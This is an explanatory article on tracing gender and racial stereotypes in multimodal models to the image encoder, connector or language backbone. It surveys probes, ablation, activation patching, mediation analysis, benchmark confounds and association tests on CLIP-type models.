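# Where biased associations arise inside multimodal models: image encoder, connector or language backbone

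## What are the parts of a multimodal model, and what does it mean for a bias to arise in one of them?

A large multimodal model (LMM) is an AI system that takes a picture and a question about it and answers in text. Such models describe scenes for blind users, moderate content and help people search image collections. Their answers can contain stereotypes. For example, a model may call a woman in a white coat a nurse and a man in the same coat a doctor. Developers usually build an LMM from three networks with separate training histories, so the stereotype could have come from any of them or from how they are combined. Finding the source matters because retraining the wrong network may leave the stereotype in place.

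### From photograph to answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open large multimodal model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Given a photograph of a female doctor in a hospital corridor and the question "What is this person's job?", it first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a piece of white coat can also contain information about the face above it.

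Next comes the connector, a small trained module that converts image vectors into inputs the language model can read. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer network that stretches each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width of the language model's own word vectors. The language backbone, a pretrained language model, then receives the 576 converted vectors along with the words of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole route as a composition of functions:

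$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\ \phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here x is the photograph, ψ is the image encoder, CONN is the connector, σ is the question, φ turns the question's words into vectors, FLAT joins the image and word vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language backbone. Information about "gender" and "job" is spread across the vectors in a form determined by training, rather than held in dedicated slots.

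Other models differ mainly in the connector. InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a Q-Former, which applies a fixed set of learned queries to extract a short summary from the image vectors. In *BLIP-2* (2023), which InstructBLIP builds on, the Q-Former has 188 million parameters and passes on only 32 vectors per picture. InstructBLIP also feeds the user's question into the Q-Former, so the summary of the doctor can change with the question.

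### What each part learned, and from what

LLaVA's image encoder is one half of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is the standard example of a contrastive encoder: an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both networks from scratch on batches of 32,768 pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the loss that training tries to lower is

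$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where s with the subscripts i and j is the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the vector of image i and the vector of caption j. The term with two equal subscripts therefore belongs to a true pair. The first logarithm rewards picking the right caption for each image out of all N captions, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns along with everything else, sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors.

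An encoder can lower the loss by using gender, even though the formula has no term for it. For example, a batch might contain two hospital portraits, one of a woman captioned "nurse on the night shift" and one of a man captioned "doctor on the night shift". If captions on the web attach "nurse" to women more often than to men, an encoder that uses the face to move the image vector toward one caption or the other will match more pairs correctly. Training reinforces this shortcut as long as it improves matching on the training data.

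LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. It takes the grid of patch vectors rather than the single image vector that CLIP's training loss compares with captions, so a bias measured in CLIP's shared image-text space may not reach the language backbone in the same form.

The backbone in LLaVA is Vicuna, a version of the language model LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA was pretrained on text alone to predict the next token. Such a model can learn to link jobs with pronouns from text about hospitals, independently of the image encoder.

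The connector starts untrained, and developers train it when they join the parts. For the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, and froze the image encoder and language backbone so that their weights did not change. They then trained the connector and backbone together on 158,000 instruction-and-response examples, with the image encoder still frozen. LLaVA-1.5 repeats the two stages with 558,000 and 665,000 examples.

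A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those 158,000 examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. Where a caption mentioned a doctor without giving a gender, GPT-4 could have supplied one, so stereotypes could also enter the model at the joining stage.

In newer models, less of the network stays frozen during training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of about 67 billion tokens that trains only the connector, followed by a stage of roughly a trillion tokens that trains all three parts. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), it is now usual to update every part during instruction tuning.

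| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, frozen throughout | Two-layer network, trained in both stages | Vicuna, frozen at first, then trained |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14, frozen throughout | Q-Former, trained throughout | FlanT5 or Vicuna, frozen throughout |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, frozen at first, then trained | Two-layer merger, trained throughout | Qwen3, frozen at first, then trained |

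Which parts of a model were frozen during training limits what we can conclude about a bias's origin. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) points out that in the LLaVA design, the training signal never reaches the image encoder. Any biased association in that encoder must therefore date from CLIP's own training on web captions. Similarly, any bias in InstructBLIP's language backbone must date from its text training, because its weights have not changed since. We can't make either inference about Qwen3-VL. A stereotype in its image encoder might come from the encoder's original captions, or it might have formed later, when errors in the backbone's answers flowed back through the connector and adjusted the encoder's weights.

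### Recognising gender and being biased by it

A biased association is a learned link between a social group and a trait, role or object that changes the model's output when only the group changes. Testing for one requires two pictures, such as one of a woman and one of a man, with the same corridor, coat, stethoscope and posture. If the model is asked for the person's job and answers "nurse" for the woman and "doctor" for the man, the test has found a biased association. If it answers "doctor" both times, the test has found none, however sharply the vectors inside the model distinguish the two people. A model that correctly answers "a woman" when asked about the person's gender has shown only that it can perceive gender, which is not a biased association.

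Researchers who look inside a model can easily mistake demographic information for a biased association, because gender is usually simple to find there. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a layer's activations, on 200 pictures of people whose gender was clear. At layer 4, it identified gender with 97% accuracy. This shows that the layer contains information about gender. Evidence of a biased association would also have to connect gender to something else, such as a job, for instance by showing that the vectors for a picture of a woman lie closer to "nurse" than those for a picture of a man. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* and conclude that a model can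 represent gender information without using it.

Some researchers try to remove the demographic information itself. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) deals with medical images such as chest X-rays, where reports seldom mention a patient's sex or race but models can still use traces of both. The researchers train the model so that its internal activations reveal as little as possible about age, sex and race, to narrow the gaps in report quality between groups. This is defensible when the task hardly needs those attributes. It would do more harm in a general-purpose assistant, because a model without gender information could not tell a blind user that the doctor in a photograph is a woman.

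### Four senses of "arise"

"The bias arises in the image encoder" can mean several things. An association is *encoded* in a part if researchers can read it from the activations there. For example, a probe trained to tell doctors from nurses might rate the woman as more nurse-like than the otherwise identical man. The association is *used* in a part if changing it there changes the model's answer. It is *first introduced* in a part if the vectors entering that part represent the two people's jobs in the same way and the vectors leaving it do not. It is *strengthened* in a part if the difference between the two people is larger in the vectors leaving that part than in those entering it.

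A hypothetical example shows that a model can introduce, use, strengthen and encode an association in different parts. Suppose that, at the output of the image encoder, the probe gives the female doctor a 52% chance of being a nurse and the male doctor 45%. The connector passes both on unchanged. The language backbone has no gender bias of its own and writes the more likely word, "nurse" for her and "doctor" for him. The image encoder introduces the association. The association is also used there, because removing the seven-point gap at that point would change the woman's label to "doctor". The backbone strengthens it by turning a small difference in probability into two different answers. All three parts encode the association, so a study that only trained probes would find it in each of them.

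In a second case, the encoder's output is the same, but the connector removes the lean toward "nurse" while keeping the information that the person is a woman. After the connector, the probe gives both doctors 40%. The backbone still writes "nurse" for the woman because it has learned from text that women in hospitals are nurses. The image encoder still encodes a biased association, but deleting it would not change the answer, because the association that produces the answer is introduced and used in the backbone.

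Both stories produce the same two answers, and swapping the image encoder's output does not distinguish them. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the woman's photograph but replaces the encoder's output vectors with the man's. The answer becomes "doctor" in both stories. In the first, the swap removes the encoder's lean toward "nurse". In the second, it removes the gender information that the backbone's stereotype depends on, and the encoder's own lean played no part in the answer. A swap at the image encoder can therefore have a large effect even when the stereotype is entirely in the language backbone. To tell the stories apart, the researcher would have to erase the lean toward "nurse" while leaving gender readable, which is much harder to do cleanly.

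In real models, the output can differ from what the layers encode. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four LMMs pictures of workers whose gender nobody could determine. For some occupations, including babysitters, the activations leaned female, yet when asked to guess, the models answered "male" for 72% to 97% of the babysitter pictures. The male signal grew from the early layers to the late ones, while the female signal peaked in the middle of the network and then shrank. So a part can weaken an association as well as strengthen it, and a reading taken at one layer may be the opposite of the model's answer. Layer readings are evidence of what is encoded, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

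### Which models researchers can open

All four senses refer to activations inside the model, which companies do not expose when they offer a model only through a chat window or a programming interface. Internal studies therefore depend on models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models studied have 7 to 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP at 7 and 13 billion, plus two models of 8 billion, and the four models in the study of ambiguous workers had 7 or 8 billion. Larger open models exist, such as Qwen3-VL at up to 235 billion, but the evidence about where biases arise comes mainly from small models, several of them designed in 2023. It is not yet known whether this evidence applies to the largest commercial systems.

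The three-part design is no longer universal, although *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still describes it as the choice of most vision-language models. Some models that keep the design now separate the parts less clearly. Qwen3-VL, for example, takes features from three depths of its image encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language backbone, so those layers mix image and language processing.

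Other developers have gone further, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Kimi K3 trains its image encoder from scratch together with the rest of the model, so bias can't come from a separate stage of caption training. Gemma 4 and Inkling have no image encoder and feed lightly processed patches directly into the backbone. The field may not settle on this design. In a controlled comparison by Brown and colleagues, models without an encoder needed about three times the computation to match the others on visual questions, and Inkling's developers added a 292-million-parameter encoder to its successor, Inkling 2 Small.

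For a model without an encoder, we have to ask which layers a bias comes from rather than which part. Brown and colleagues found that their encoder-free model kept reworking its image vectors through blocks 4 to 13 of the backbone, using the same weights that process the words of the question. A stereotype that formed in those blocks would therefore involve both visual and language processing.

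## How can a biased answer be traced to one component?

Some methods for tracing a biased answer only read a model's vectors, so they can show at most that a component encodes an association. Others change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes, which can show that the model uses the association. No single method cleanly shows where an association first appears or grows stronger.

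### Association tests and probes

An embedding association test measures whether one group's vectors lie closer to some attribute than another group's do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it for word vectors in 2017, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists later versions for sentences, images and CLIP. To run it on CLIP, a researcher might collect pictures of women (X), pictures of men (Y), captions about nurses (A) and captions about doctors (B). Each picture w gets a score, its average cosine similarity to the nurse captions minus its average similarity to the doctor captions. The effect size d then compares the two groups of pictures:

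$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),\qquad d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A positive d means the pictures of women lie closer to "nurse". By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the pictures between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. An image encoder without a text encoder cannot process captions, so the image version of the test in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) uses pictures for the attributes too.

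The test can show only that an association is encoded, and even that result needs careful interpretation. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports a variance of 0.62 in the effect size d when the tests used pictures and words from earlier studies. That is a standard deviation of about 0.8, as big as a "large" effect, though some of it reflects real differences between models and between tests. In *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021), even a network with random weights showed significant biases in some categories, so an untrained network is a useful control. Comparing d across layers is also risky because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, and d can rise from one layer to the next only because the scores are closer together.

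The researcher trains a probe on the model's activations for most of a set of labelled pictures, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If the probe is meant to tell nurses from doctors, the training pictures must include equal numbers of men and women in each job. Otherwise the probe will learn to use gender as a shortcut for the job, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the probe's stereotype to the model.

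Probing before and after the connector can suggest that the connector introduced or strengthened an association. But a simple probe can miss an association that is already present in the vectors entering the connector, if they encode it in a form the probe can't detect.

### Removing information, with a random control

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

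Researchers can also ablate a property, such as gender, instead of a component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with grammatical properties in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a probe to predict a property from BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly in a version of the task where it could see the word it had to predict.

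| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet deleting that information did not make BERT any worse at predicting a word it could see, and lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points when the word was hidden. So a probe can succeed on information that the model hardly uses. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on a property.

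The random control is just as important. Deleting syntactic dependency greatly reduces accuracy, but random deletion reduces it almost as much, because both remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors. Coarse part of speech gives a clearer result, since deleting it lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random deletion. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 92% or more for every property except syntactic dependency, where it reached only 74%, so deleting syntactic dependency had also removed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes deletion methods intended to remove the target more precisely.

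When applied to gender, this method tests whether later layers use gender information from a given layer. It can't show where the model links gender to jobs, for the same reason that swapping the encoder's output can't.

### Replacing activations

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation replacement, also called patching, as a method with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the man's photograph and saves its activations. The second run uses the woman's photograph and gives the ordinary answer, "nurse". The third run uses the woman's photograph again, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one layer, position or attention head with the saved values from the man's run. (An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between positions.) If the answer shifts toward "doctor", the overwritten activations carried a difference between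 the photographs that the model uses. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer, and they have also done so on the language backbones of LMMs.

Replacement is more targeted than ablation because it leaves alone whatever the photographs share, such as the corridor and the coat. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting the man's values into the woman's run tests whether her original values were necessary for "nurse", while putting hers into his run tests whether they are sufficient for it. Suppose the backbone writes "nurse" only when two heads both signal a woman. Overwriting either head in the woman's run breaks the answer, so both look important, but inserting only one head's female signal into the man's run has no effect. If one signal were enough, inserting it into the man's run would produce "nurse", but overwriting one head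 in the woman's run would change nothing because the other would still produce "nurse".

Some attention heads act as backups that take over when a researcher disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An important head would then appear to have only about 30% of its real influence.

An intervention may also create an activation that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two numbers whose natural values fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The researchers found that three common intervention methods cause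 similar departures in real networks. These departures are harmless if later layers ignore them, but misleading if they activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models, where they stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence. One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers trained a method to find the direction in a layer that best switches the pronoun, and 81% to 100% of its successes ran mainly through planted pathways. Checking how close the altered activations were to natural ones did not help, and on the gender task two such distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the false successes.

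The problem seems much rarer in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual downstream units. But the share was about 30% for one restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about singular and plural verbs. Liu and Chen's check can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The risk is greatest for methods that search for any direction that changes the answer, so their results need more checking than those from a plain swap between two matched photographs.

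Even a sound replacement result shows only where information takes effect during a run. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from the information's source in the model's weights.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures the effects of replacement. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted it from medical statistics to find gender effects in GPT-2, an early text-only language model. They gave the model a sentence such as "The nurse said that" and measured y, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. A model with no preference would score 1. For the nurse, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. They then changed "nurse" to "man", which raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%,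 so y rose to about 13.1.

Let z be the component under study, which statisticians call the mediator. Write "orig" for the original sentence and "edit" for the changed one. The three effects, averaged over all sentences, are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Total effect}&=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{edit}}(u)}{y_{\text{orig}}(u)}-1\right]\\[4pt]\text{Direct effect}&=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{edit},\,z_{\text{orig}}}(u)}{y_{\text{orig}}(u)}-1\right]\\[4pt]\text{Indirect effect}&=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{orig},\,z_{\text{edit}}}(u)}{y_{\text{orig}}(u)}-1\right]\end{aligned}$$

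To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the sentence but holds the component at its original value, so any change in the answer must come through other parts of the model. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original sentence and sets only the component to the value it would have had with the changed sentence.

In the nurse example, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Suppose that giving one head its "man" value while the sentence still says "nurse" raises y to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 1. If y reaches 12 when the sentence says "man" but the head keeps its "nurse" value, the direct effect is about 84.7. The two add up to 85.7, which is 6.9 less than the total effect. The difference is an interaction, because the head has more influence when the rest of the model is also processing "man".

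Vig and colleagues ran the test on 2,873 sentences about professions. The average total effect was 112.28 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the effect came from training. But the measure combines the assumption that a nurse is "she" with the knowledge that a man is "he", and much of the effect comes from that ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would score y = 1 for the original sentence, and if it still scored 13.1 for "man", its total effect would be 12.1.

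Their other experiment comes closer to a biased association as defined earlier. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the researchers compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring", then changed "she" to "he". A model without gender stereotypes would choose between the continuations in the same way for both pronouns. Across all 160 sentences, the total effect was 0.115 in GPT-2 small and 0.66 in the largest version. After the researchers dropped sentences with negative or small effects, it was 0.25 and 1.05.

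In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing them all, and the first six that the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. Across model sizes, the sum of the heads' individual effects was close to their joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3%. This was not true of neurons in the professions experiment. Their individual effects summed to 4.0, while changing them all together produced the full effect of 112.3, so testing neurons only one at a time would have missed almost all of it.

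*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why the heads' effects added up so well. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model shrinks when the two inputs are similar, and Vig and colleagues changed only one pronoun. Photographs of two different people in two different rooms differ much more, so researchers who use them should expect larger interactions. Researchers also define the indirect effect in two ways. Vig and colleagues insert the changed component into the original run, whereas others restore the original component in the changed run and measure how much of the effect disappears. The results differ by exactly the interaction, so two studies can correctly report different indirect effects for the same head.

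Mediation also cannot distinguish between the large parts of an LMM when the whole image signal passes through each of them. In LLaVA-1.5, the photograph reaches the language backbone only through the encoder's 576 vectors, so replacing all of them with the man's vectors is the same as showing the model the man's photograph. The indirect effect through the encoder therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero, wherever the stereotype lies. The same holds for the connector's output, so mediation would attribute 100% of the effect to each part. Mediation is informative only when the researcher changes part of the signal, such as certain heads or positions, or when the effect can take more than one route. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) used it on an object detector whose image and text encoders are parallel routes.

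### Changing a whole side of the model

A simpler approach is to remove the picture. The researcher asks the same question with the original photograph, with a blank image and with no image. The question must state the person's gender, for example "This woman works in a hospital. What is her job?" Otherwise, the inputs for women and men would be identical without the photograph, and there could be no gap between the answers. If a gap remains when only the words give the gender, the language backbone encodes the association and can produce it unaided. This does not prove that the backbone produces the bias when a photograph is present, since the model may answer differently with one. A blank image is also an unusual input and may trigger a default answer.

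Researchers can debias one component, keep the others frozen, and repeat the original test. For example, they might retrain the image encoder or delete directions from its output. If the measured bias shrinks, the answer depended on something that debiasing removed. If it persists, the remaining components can produce it without what was removed.

If repairing the encoder reduces the bias, the result is harder to interpret than if it doesn't. The repair may have removed the encoder's own bias or only the gender signal, and asking the repaired model for the person's gender helps distinguish the two. The frozen connector was also trained on the old vectors, so the repair may simply have made the image harder to process. The natural control is a random change of the same size, which Elazar and colleagues also used.

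### When two repairs overlap

Repairing one part at a time can give a misleading picture of how much each part contributes to a bias, even when every measurement is correct. Consider a hypothetical LMM that answers questions about pictures of hospital staff, where both the picture and the question indicate the person's gender. The model labels women as nurses 10 percentage points more often than men. When a researcher debiases only the vision side, by replacing the image vectors with their average over matched photographs of women and men, the gap falls to 4 points. Debiasing only the language side reduces it to 5 points, and debiasing both reduces it to 3.

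The two repairs remove 6 and 5 points of the gap when made separately, and 7 when made together. The separate effects add up to 11 points, more than the whole gap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a joint effect always equals the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term, which here is −4 points (7 = 6 + 5 − 4).

The likeliest reading is that 4 points of the gap need both sides. The picture tells the backbone that the person is a woman, and the backbone supplies the link to nursing, so either repair breaks the chain. Another 2 points come from the vision side alone, 1 from the language side alone, and 3 survive both repairs. (Other combinations, with effects that partly cancel out, could produce the same totals.)

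The share of each side depends on which repair comes first:

| Order of repair | Removed by the vision repair | Removed by the language repair | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision first | 6 (from 10 to 4) | 1 (from 4 to 3) | 7 |
| Language first | 2 (from 5 to 3) | 5 (from 10 to 5) | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly. If v is the number of points that a set of repairs removes, V is the vision repair and L the language repair, then

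$$\phi_V=\tfrac12\,v(V)+\tfrac12\,[v(V,L)-v(L)]=\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac12\,(7-5)=4$$

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\,v(L)+\tfrac12\,[v(V,L)-v(V)]=\tfrac12\cdot 5+\tfrac12\,(7-6)=3$$

These shares usefully add up to 7, but they do so by splitting the 4 shared points equally, which is a convention and not evidence of how the model works. They are also the wrong numbers for some decisions. A developer who can make only one repair should compare the gains from each repair alone, 6 and 5 points. If the language side has already been repaired, fixing the vision side will gain 2 points, not its share of 4.

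Interactions can also hide a bias. If each side could produce the full gap without the other, repairing only one would leave the gap unchanged, and testing one repair at a time would suggest that neither side contributed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a mild version of this in GPT-2, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. The effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they disabled the heads that normally perform the task.

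Only changing both parts at once can detect such patterns. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined 185 runs in three language models and calculated, for each connection between two components, an interaction it might hide. In 171 runs, replacing both components together made the interaction over ten times more visible, in mean square, than replacing them one at a time.

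Even connected components may interact only weakly. When Kadu and colleagues tested a known connection between two heads in GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Each study has to measure whether the sides of an LMM behave more like these heads or like the hospital example. For two parts, this takes four conditions: the full model, each repair alone and both together. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there are far too many combinations to test.

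### When the benchmark confounds gender with its surroundings

All of these methods start from a measured bias, and that measurement can be wrong. Many benchmarks use ordinary photographs, in which women and men appear in different places with different objects. A measured gap between the two sets of pictures may then reflect a kitchen or a tennis racket rather than the person's gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (ICCV 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested how serious this problem is.

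The researchers first checked whether a classifier could predict a person's gender from the surroundings in four widely used benchmarks. One classifier saw only a list of the objects in the picture, another saw only the background with the person blacked out, and two others saw only coarse patterns of colour or brightness. Since the researchers balanced the pictures by gender, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

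| Benchmark | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

Next they altered the surroundings and measured the bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. A study with human viewers confirmed that people could still recognise gender in the altered pictures. Six generative models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with yes, no or unsure. The bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five CLIP-type models, the researchers searched for phrases such as "A photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed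 from an even split between women and men. If M is the bias score on the original pictures and M′ the score on the altered ones, the relative shift is

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|$$

Blacking out 10% of the objects shifted LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20.1% on average and one CLIP model's by 16.6%. Blurring the background caused the largest shifts, 202.74% for LLaVA-OneVision on MIAP and 51.01% for the same CLIP model on PHASE. Changing the brightness, which is a poor guide to gender in most of the benchmarks, usually shifted the scores by less than 10%. Rankings also changed, with Qwen2-VL going from the least biased generative model on FACET to the second most biased when the researchers masked objects.

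Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks reflect responses to the surroundings "rather than actual gender bias", but their results support a weaker claim. A shift of 20% leaves most of a measured gap in place, and the largest percentages may come from tiny gaps. They excluded only scores below 0.005, so a gap that grew from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points would count as a 200% shift.

Some of the change in scores also looks like noise. For Qwen2-VL on FACET, masking 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects shifted the score by 41%, 2% and 69%, respectively. The theoretical argument assumes that altering the images keeps the overall mix of objects and backgrounds the same. Black boxes change that mix, so part of the shift may come from the images looking unusual. The size of the shift correlated only moderately with how well a feature predicted gender, at 0.31 for generative models and 0.54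 for the CLIP models.

Still, the problem is serious for anyone tracing a bias to a component. If kitchens appear more often in pictures of women, a large effect in the image encoder may come from its recognition of kitchens. Matched photographs avoid this, but making them usually requires an image generator, which can add biases of its own. Hirota and colleagues avoided generators for that reason and recommend publishing Δ alongside every bias score. A tracing study could apply the same check by repeating its attributions on altered pictures. If the image encoder's share of the bias drops when the background is blurred, part of that share probably came from the background.

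## Do contrastive image-text models already hold biased associations?

Contrastive image-text models do hold biased associations, and researchers have been finding them since soon after CLIP's release in 2021. In 2022, Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP placed White faces closer to collective in-group words than it placed Asian, Latino or Black faces, as Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. Most early studies looked at one model or a handful, but newer ones compare more than a hundred, so researchers can study which aspects of a model's training the associations depend on.

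### Association tests on 131 models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* applied 26 embedding association tests to 131 CLIP-type models. The tests measured how strongly the models associate concepts with pleasant or unpleasant words or pictures. Each test gives an effect size d, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Flowers and weapons served as a check because people agree that flowers are pleasant and weapons are unpleasant.

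| Group expected to be closer to "pleasant" | Compared with | Mean d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women | Men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young people | Old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The associations with race and gender are small on average and vary a lot. In 79% of the 3,406 results, d had the same sign as the human association, but that figure includes the tests with flowers and weapons. The gender result is that women were closer to "pleasant" than men, a stereotype psychologists have documented in people. It has little to do with jobs.

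The average for age is misleading because it combines opposite results. Older people were closer to "pleasant" in tests that used only pictures, while younger people were closer to it in tests that used only text.

### Classification tests

A classification test comes closer to what users see, because it records which label the model picks. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested CLIP models on about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, which is balanced by race and gender, and about 4,900 pictures of people in everyday scenes from PATA. For each picture, the model chose the closest caption from a set. One set contained crime-related and non-human labels, and the others contained positive and negative adjectives for warmth ("communion") and competence ("agency").

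If a model gives a label to a share p of the pictures in groups A and B, the skew is

$$S_{A,B}=\max\left(\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_A-p_B|}{p_A}\right)$$

Skew is how much higher a model's labeling rate is for one group than for the other, so a model that labels 12% of one group and 8% of the other as criminal has a skew of 0.5. On the FairFace portraits, the smaller of two original CLIP models had a gender skew of 1.19 for crime labels, meaning it gave them to one gender more than twice as often as to the other. It also chose a negative warmth adjective for 62% of all portraits, a harm that skew doesn't measure.

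Real portraits differ in more than race and gender, so *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 synthetic faces in which age, gender, race, smile, lighting and pose vary independently. It measured how much closer each face was to a caption such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person". Age, gender and race all shifted the scores when everything else stayed fixed, which is good evidence of biased associations in the sense used here. The faces of Black women received extreme scores across ages and expressions.

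In the same experiment, smiling shifted the scores more than age did, and lighting shifted them about as much as age did. Facial expression can therefore distort a gender gap measured on ordinary photographs, just as backgrounds can.

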